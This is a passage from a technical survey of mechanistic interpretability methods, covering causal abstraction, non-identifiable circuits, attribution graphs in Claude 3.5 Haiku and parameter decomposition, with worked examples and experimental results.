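Across all sizes, fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement that passed, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first medians are underestimates, because for those networks Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the parts.

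### One circuit with 24 interpretations

The huge circuit-first numbers need careful reading. For one circuit in the second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations, with the cut-off that turns each neuron's activation into a 0 or a 1. The cut-offs show that both of the circuit's first-layer neurons are most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. In effect, each neuron counts the inputs that are on. But a logic gate has only two values, so treating the neuron as a gate requires choosing a cut-off.

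| Inputs | Activation of either neuron | Low cut-off: NAND ("not both") | High cut-off: NOR ("neither") | NAND and not NOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | High | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is XOR. In 12 of the 24 interpretations, the first neuron is the NAND gate and the second is the NOR gate. In the other 12, the roles are reversed. Ordinary runs can't distinguish between these two assignments because each neuron carries the information for both gates.

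An interchange intervention could distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose the network runs on the base input (0, 1), but the first neuron's value is replaced with the one it takes on the source input (0, 0). If that neuron is the NAND gate, its value is 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 1. If it is the NOR gate, its value changes from 0 to 1, and the output should become 0. These predictions conflict, so at least one interpretation must be wrong. The circuit-first search didn't include this test and only required the gates to match ordinary runs.

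Some of the 24 differ even less. Two of them give the same neuron the same cut-off but label it with different gates. These gates disagree only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which can't happen because both inputs would have to be on and off at once.

The algorithm-first results for this network are much tidier. Of the four formulas that passed, two are the same formula with the labels 0 and 1 reversed, and the other two add a redundant step. The algorithm is therefore close to unique, and most of the remaining doubt is about location, because either of two neurons can hold "A or B". But the main example shows that swap tests don't always narrow down the algorithm this far.

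Méloux and colleagues also found that training the networks to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations too. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations with each added gate, up to four. This result is more encouraging for a model of a whole network. Such a model has to explain every behaviour with the same parts, so it may have fewer competing explanations than a circuit for a single behaviour.

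### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in whole neurons. In larger networks a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap the value of one coordinate, then convert back to the original coordinates. The 20-degree rotation that separated two mixed inputs was an alignment map. A common method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map until the swaps produce the outputs that the proposed algorithm predicts.

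Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes the swap test on every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
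2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

The second condition means that a layer's activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store that value in one coordinate and everything else in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into activations. The third condition guarantees that some activations lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts, and the map can be built to return those. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

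In the adding example, a network computed $x + z$ first, and a swap exposed the false claim that one of its units held $x + y$. An unrestricted map can hide the error. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, the false model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If the map converts the swapped coordinates into activations very close to those the network has on (4, 5, 3), the network will return 12, and the false model will pass only because of the map.

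Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions mild. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds one, using the indirect object task and Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps were small neural networks of up to eight layers.

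Only the two larger models ever learn the task, yet the swaps agreed with the algorithm 100 per cent of the time in untrained models of every size. The largest model begins to do the task about 3,000 steps into training, but the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained.

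The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they can't do the task. The experiments on them are in one way more worrying than the theorem, since ordinary training found a map that made a network appear to implement an algorithm for a task it couldn't do.

But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training, which suggests the map had learned about particular names. In another experiment, on comparing pairs of number lists, no map did better than chance for one of the three algorithms. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it.

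They call the problem a dilemma because the obvious remedy, allowing only linear maps, will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly. Complex maps can find such a variable, but they can also find variables that aren't there, and there is no established rule for how much complexity to allow.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had made many comparisons without correcting for false positives that arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which shares several authors with the XOR study, argues that interpretability has the same problem and others that are harder to correct.

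Its main remedy is to run the whole analysis again on random networks of the same design. If $B$ random networks give scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ and the trained network gives $T$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

A small value means that random networks seldom score as well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. They first trained probes on BERT, an older Google language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results could not be distinguished from those for the same layer in random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Random layers preserve much information about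 which words are in the text, and a probe can use it even though the network has computed nothing useful.

Some findings pass the test. The 160-million-weight Pythia model, the smaller of the two that learn the indirect object task, also encodes where places are. Its word embeddings already contain much of this information, and random layers degrade it slightly. The trained model's final layers encode it clearly better than the random ones do, so training added something.

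A probe shows only that information is present, but the same comparison can also test causal claims. For the eight-layer maps, it would give a p-value of about 1, because untrained Pythia models score as well as trained ones. The trained model's perfect score is therefore no evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

Random networks help to expose explanations of nothing, but they don't choose between two good explanations of something. For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions $q$ about the network $\mathfrak{C}$ they want answered and how often each matters ($\mu$), which explanations $e$ they allow, and how they measure error ($D$). The best explanation has the smallest average error,

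$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big],$$

where $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer. If exactly one explanation has the smallest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to return. They should also report how much the result varies with the data and the random starting point, as they would for any other estimate.

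### Restricting the maps

The most direct reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, because the proof that any algorithm fits then no longer applies. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. If that holds generally, the restriction would miss few causal variables.

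But linear maps can also go wrong. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained one on a Pythia model so that swapping the gender of a sentence's subject changed the verb from singular to plural. English has no such rule for the model to learn. The map worked by joining two unrelated directions in the model's activations, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that makes a plural verb more likely. It converted a difference along the first into a change along the second, so the swap succeeded even though the model itself never connects them.

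A more troubling case involves the carry in addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, a person adds the units, carries 1 and then adds the tens. If Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could.

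Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in those two coordinates as in the gender example. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular one raised or lowered the answer by 10. Deleting both directions reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needs them. The researchers could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which makes no sense as arithmetic.

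This is good evidence against that variable, but it isn't conclusive, because other parts of the network may compensate for the deletion. The network may also store the carry in some other way. Sutter and colleagues proved that pure rotations can produce parasite features too, under stricter conditions. Simple maps therefore make a single whole-network model more credible, but we still need to check that the network uses the information in each variable during normal operation.

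### Shorter explanations and new interventions

Another reply is to prefer the shortest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They ask whether one should reject an explanation because it has one more node than an entirely different one, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a tiny example in which simplicity can't decide between two explanations. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Parts $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only $A$ gives the right output on both inputs, and so does a circuit with only $B$. The two circuits are equally short, and swapping the names $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so no reasonable measure of simplicity can rank one circuit above the other.

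| | Full network | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show that each small circuit fails one intervention, and only the explanation that contains both parts passes them all. So in this example, the shortest explanations that fit ordinary runs are both wrong.

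Judging explanations by their predictions for new interventions is the most promising way to save the idea of a single whole-network model. If some explanation is exactly right, each intervention can only rule out its rivals. The example also suggests that backup mechanisms are a bigger problem for partial explanations than for complete ones. The circuits for $A$ and $B$ are rival explanations only because each leaves out the other's part, and a model of the whole network would include both.

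As in the search for circuits, it is hard to know which interventions to try, especially since a backup in a large network may work only in certain contexts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that there can be more than one map between a given network and algorithm.

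### Accepting several models

The remaining reply is to stop looking for a single explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, one model of a network might be best for predicting its answers and another for changing its behaviour, and neither has to be the true one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position, but holds that once researchers have fixed the purpose, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, there is a fact about which explanation is best.

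This means giving up the idea that a network has one correct causal model, but not necessarily giving up on a model of the whole network. Two complete models that agree on every intervention would be like the two formulations of mechanics, and a safety argument could use either. The XOR interpretations that swap NAND for NOR, however, agree on every ordinary run but disagree about what happens when someone changes a neuron, so accepting both would mean accepting at least one false prediction.

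## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Méloux and colleagues could list the candidate explanations because their networks had only a handful of neurons. Nobody can make such a list for a commercial language model. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a way to trace how such a model arrives at a single word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024.

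The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects consisted of attention heads and described one task across many sentences. An attribution graph is made of much finer parts, but it describes only one prompt.

### Replacing neurons with features

A sparse autoencoder finds features at one point in a network. It doesn't show how those features produce the features in the next layer, because the block of neurons in between is not linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, a second network that imitates what a layer computes, using a few active features at a time. Its features replace the neurons, so researchers can calculate the effect of one feature on another directly.

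In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron block at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

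JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, except that $\hat{y}^\ell$ has to match the real neurons' output.

Letting features write to many layers makes the explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered a single layer gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed those features into features in the first layer.

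The team trained transcoders of several sizes for Haiku and for an 18-layer research model. These figures are for the largest ones:

| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training text | 3 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens |

Replacing every block of neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads. This would be a serious candidate for a causal model of everything except attention if it behaved like the original, but the research model's replacement chose the same most likely token as the original on only 50 per cent of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones, on which the original's most likely token was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent. Errors also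 build up in the replacement, because each layer works from the slightly wrong output of earlier layers.

### Making the copy exact on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model until it matches the original on that prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its activations.
2. At every layer and token, work out the difference between the real neurons' output and the transcoder's. Add this difference back as a constant, called an error term.
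3. Freeze the attention patterns, so that each head draws on the same positions in the same proportions as in the recorded run. Do the same for the factors by which the model rescales its residual stream.

The corrected copy now gives exactly the same output as the original. This match doesn't measure the quality of the features, because error terms would make even a random dictionary match. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point but diverges from it further away.

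With attention frozen, the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a simple product,

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes between the two features through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The effects on a target add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 4 from features for Texas, 3 from features for saying a capital, −1 from others and 2 from error terms. Its input is 8, and the graph shows where all of it came from, although nobody can interpret the part from the error terms.

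Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. To decide which to keep, the researchers ignore the signs and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these shares, then $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

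For instance, if Texas features supply 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 0.4 of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and one connection in 500.

Pruning more nodes makes a graph simpler but less complete. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning it accounted for roughly 87 per cent of the input to the important nodes. With 55 nodes, the score was 0.70, and with 27 it was 0.58. After pruning, a person labels the remaining features and groups those with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

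### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. One goes through the state. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for saying a capital to activate "say Austin". The other is a memorised link, which appears as direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

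The graph describes the corrected copy, so the team tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. They inhibited a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values.

| Change to Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
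| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, so the last test closely resembles an interchange intervention. This test is the strongest evidence in the example, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not lead to Sacramento. It also avoids one of the problems that Sutter and colleagues found. Their misleading variables came from maps trained to make swaps succeed, whereas Anthropic trained its transcoder only to imitate the neurons. *ADAG* (2026) cites very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B.

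The other tests provide weaker evidence than they seem to. If Dallas features feed directly into Texas features and attention stays frozen, inhibiting the first is almost certain to weaken the second, because the experiment repeats the arithmetic behind the graph. The informative results are the changes further along in the network, especially in the output. Setting features to zero often changed too little, so the team had to push them well beyond their normal range, and features taken from another prompt often had to be much stronger than normal. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually chose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect, and checked the direction of the changes rather than their exact size.

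To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers inhibited the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, inhibiting the feature for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The attribution graph correctly separated the last digit from the size of the answer, but it could not reliably predict which wrong digit would appear.

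Unlike most searches for circuits, the method can also find mechanisms that nobody proposed in advance. When asked to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before it. Inhibiting "rabbit" there made Haiku write a line that ended naturally in "habit". The team found such plans in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

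### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms account for part of the rest. The research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In the graph for this answer, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and 39 per cent to error terms. With single-layer transcoders, only 37 per cent traced back to the words. Error terms can dominate on unusual text. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not find out what had set off the refusal.

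The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular words, because the method freezes attention patterns. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". Researchers had explained this mechanism years earlier in much smaller models. The omission is more serious for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945, but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. The interventions can't supply the missing explanation, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in those as well.

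A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and turned off by familiar names. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires explaining why those features are inactive, but an attribution graph shows only active features. The researchers found the inactive ones by comparing the Jordan question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". In general, they would have to pick the relevant features out of tens of millions of inactive ones.

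A bigger dictionary would reduce the errors but could make the features harder to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. People can group these narrow features by hand for each prompt, but then it is hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism.

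Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person reading a graph can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the interventions. Anthropic estimates a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At one to two hours per graph and one graph per token, a 100-token answer would take 100 to 200 hours to explain.

These gaps are serious for anyone who wants to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a model using their method would be only modest evidence that none exists, since they could easily have missed one.

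### How much performance the features lose

The percentage of reconstruction error doesn't show how much ability the model loses. One way to measure that loss is to run the model on the reconstructed activations and estimate how much training compute a normal model would need to predict text equally well. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that inserting a sparse autoencoder into a single layer usually reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, which kept the equivalent of 10 per cent of the compute.

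Research papers often make the loss look much smaller. In an example from the replies to Bushnaq, a model has a prediction loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the autoencoder and to 13 if the layer's activity is removed. The autoencoder has "recovered" 10 of the 11 points, or 91 per cent. That is an easy standard to beat, because removing a layer's activity nearly destroys the model. Late in training, a large increase in compute produces only a small reduction in loss, so going from 2 back to 3 undoes most of the training.

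Bushnaq's range is a rough estimate that depends on extrapolated scaling curves, and few papers report enough to check it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still uses the GPT-4 figure to show how much worse a model performs when it runs on reconstructed activations. Neither number applies directly to Anthropic's transcoders. They replace the neurons in every layer, so errors have more chances to build up, but they leave the residual stream and the attention heads in place. The 50 per cent agreement on the next token can't be converted into compute without knowing how much the replacement model's loss rose.

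The missing performance might come from features that a larger dictionary would find. Bushnaq also suggests a deeper reason why a dictionary might fail. Suppose a model has directions for 1,000 animals within a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others respond only to size, whether of an animal or a house. The size circuit appears to have a thousand small connections if the dictionary lists animals, and the elephant circuit appears to have fifty if it lists attributes. If the dictionary lists both, half of every circuit's input comes from the wrong kind of entry.

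One critic replied that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only common combinations of them. Bushnaq answers that circuits that respond to elephants would still be unreadable in a graph made of attributes. The model in the example is imaginary, so how often this happens in real models is an open question. Still, the example is one of the arguments for splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations.

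### The same output by another route

Accurate reconstruction would still not guarantee a correct causal model, because a transcoder could learn to produce a layer's output by a different mechanism from the one in the network. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms give the same result.

The cross-layer design adds to this risk. Suppose a network computes an intermediate result in layer 4 and uses it in layer 5. A feature in layer 1 can write straight to layer 5, so the transcoder can produce the final result without the intermediate one. The graph would then be shorter than the real computation and would mispredict the effect of changing layer 4. The Copenhagen example may be one case. With single-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the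 same, the shorter graph omits it.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict interventions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared its effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the effects in the right order. They also made the same changes to the original model and the corrected copy. One layer later, the two responses had similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8). The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the predicted size of an effect could become badly wrong. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones on direction, even though they reconstruct activations better.

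### From one prompt to the whole network

An attribution graph is accurate for only one prompt. Its error terms, attention patterns and set of active features come from a single run, and a different prompt changes all of them. Applying the Dallas graph to a question about Oakland would require running the original model again to record new values. Collecting more graphs doesn't solve this, because a set of recorded runs contains no rule for calculating the next one. Ameisen and colleagues describe the long-term goal of circuits research as a set of readable units with readable connections that hold for every input, and say their own graphs fall short of it.

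The transcoder does contain some connections that don't depend on the prompt. The virtual weight between two features measures how strongly what one writes to the residual stream feeds into the other:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell},\ W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle.$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and target features read. With 30 million features, there are hundreds of trillions of pairs. All the features share the same residual stream, which has far too few dimensions to keep them apart, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, even if the two features are unrelated. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game, and many made no sense.

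The accidental weights can be large. The team took 1,000 features of the research model and checked whether the features joined by each of their connections were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the strongest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

One remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together:

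$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution) is zero for two features that are never active together, however large $V_{st}$ is. With this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But TWERA can also give a high value to a tiny weight between features that are often active together, and it removes real connections in which one feature always switches another off, because those two are never active together.

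An interference weight has no effect in ordinary text, but it is still part of the transcoder's arithmetic and may start to matter if an experimenter forces on the two features it connects, which never normally occur together. A causal model that leaves out interference weights is easier to read but predicts the effects of such interventions less well. Virtual weights also leave out everything that travels through attention.

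The clearest success came from restricting the problem to addition. The researchers could plot when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the connections between features made sense. They could also explain why the model needs an intermediate step. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, so it cannot respond only when the total is 5. The model therefore uses intermediate features that act like small lookup tables, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these feed the features that represent totals.

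Even for addition, the team mislabelled features when they relied on example passages. They labelled a feature for 6 + 9 as "the total ends in 5", and only the complete plots showed the mistake. No such plots exist for features about refusals or unfamiliar names.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a more practical use for the corrected weights. When a Claude model is asked for the colour of grass, it activates two features that both seem to mean "green". Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second doesn't change it. The corrected weights connect the first feature to features for naming colours and the second to features for colour codes. Consistent with this, inhibiting the second changed the answer to a question about the code for green. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it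 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, Opus scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the downstream connections. The connections help, but predicting the effect of a single feature is still hard.

### Extensions and an independent replication

In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining attention patterns and adding them to the graphs. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on the product of a query from the first and a key from the second. The query and key are each a sum over features, so their product splits into contributions from pairs of features. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important pair would be "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The drawback is that 235 active features at each position can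 produce about 55,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of words. The work of one attention pattern may also be spread over several heads. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced attention tracing on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

Other researchers can now make graphs for open models. Anthropic released a free library in May 2025, and Neuronpedia reports that several groups have written their own versions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that also takes images, but still relies on human experts to get from the graph to the final circuit. *ADAG* is meant to automate that step. It sorts features into 64 groups by what influences them and what they influence, and a language model writes the descriptions.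 *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) also automates the grouping. Automation could save many hours, but each graph would still cover only one prompt.

The interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the later-year task that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC on GPT-2 small. An earlier study of the network's neurons had found that together they raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which reached 59 per cent token accuracy, and made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

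The graph did contain relevant features. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" is active just before the later dates in passages full of years, even when a date is in Roman numerals. But its direct effect on the output hardly depends on the starting year, so it can raise the score of 62 even when the starting year is 90. The neurons in the earlier study adjusted to the starting year. Goodfire suggests that the feature may work differently alongside other features than it appears to in isolation.

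Another feature affects the output only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and favours answers from about 10 to 30. If the transcoder handles other starting years with other narrow features, a graph for 1711 won't show them. A researcher would have to make graphs for many more years to recover a rule that the earlier study found in the neurons.

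## Splitting all the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model

Another approach avoids the mismatch between a transcoder and the layer it imitates by splitting up the network's own weights. The pieces, called parameter components, add up to the original weights, and the aim is for the network to need only a few of them on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to split a whole language model this way, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, though the model was small.

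They think this comes closer to the mechanism because the weights do the computing and the activations are only the results. Any selection of the pieces is also a possible set of weights for the same network. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it replaces, so it can compute things the layer couldn't. Its designers also have to guess in advance what form the computation takes. Splitting the weights requires fewer such guesses and works the same way for neurons and attention.

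But a sum can be split in endless ways. For example, 7 is 3 + 4, and it is also 100 − 93. Staying within the network's own design therefore isn't enough to determine the split, which also depends on what other conditions the pieces have to satisfy.

### Four requirements

A weight matrix $W$ turns one list of numbers into another. The method writes it as a sum of very simple matrices and a remainder:

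$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each piece $U_cV_c^{\top}$ has rank one, so it reads from a single direction, $V_c$, and writes to a single direction, $U_c$. If $V_c = (1, 0)$ and $U_c = (0, 2)$, the piece turns the input (3, 5) into (0, 6). It doubles the 3 and puts the result in the second coordinate, and the 5 has no effect. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.

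The pieces have to meet four requirements:

1. They add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Any set of pieces that includes the needed ones gives the network's output.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as a single piece. A real mechanism may need several rank-one pieces in different matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also have a procedure for grouping them. They seldom used it because the individual pieces were usually interpretable already.

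The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, dates from early 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a model with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers to store. Researchers also had to decide in advance how many components each input would use, and the method relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to which components matter. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey) switched to rank-one components and tested them with random ablations. This recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. The 2026 method adds a search for the most damaging ablations.

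### A failure that random ablations miss

To find out which pieces are necessary for a given input, the researchers train a second network alongside the pieces. This network takes the language model's activations as input and gives each piece, at each token, a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the piece is necessary there, and 0 means removing some or all of it should make no difference. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model.

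The importance values limit how much of each piece an ablation may remove. The ablation multiplies a piece by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can be kept, removed or cut down to any fraction. The third requirement is that the output stays the same for every choice of $r$ for every piece. Nobody can test them all, so the question is which ones to try.

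Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and the right one is 8 points ahead. Piece A adds 10 points to the wrong word's score and piece B subtracts 10, so they cancel. The second network has mistakenly given both an importance of 0. If an ablation keeps a share $m_A$ of one and $m_B$ of the other, the wrong word's probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,8-10(m_A-m_B)}}.$$

| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Probability of the wrong word |
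|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03% |
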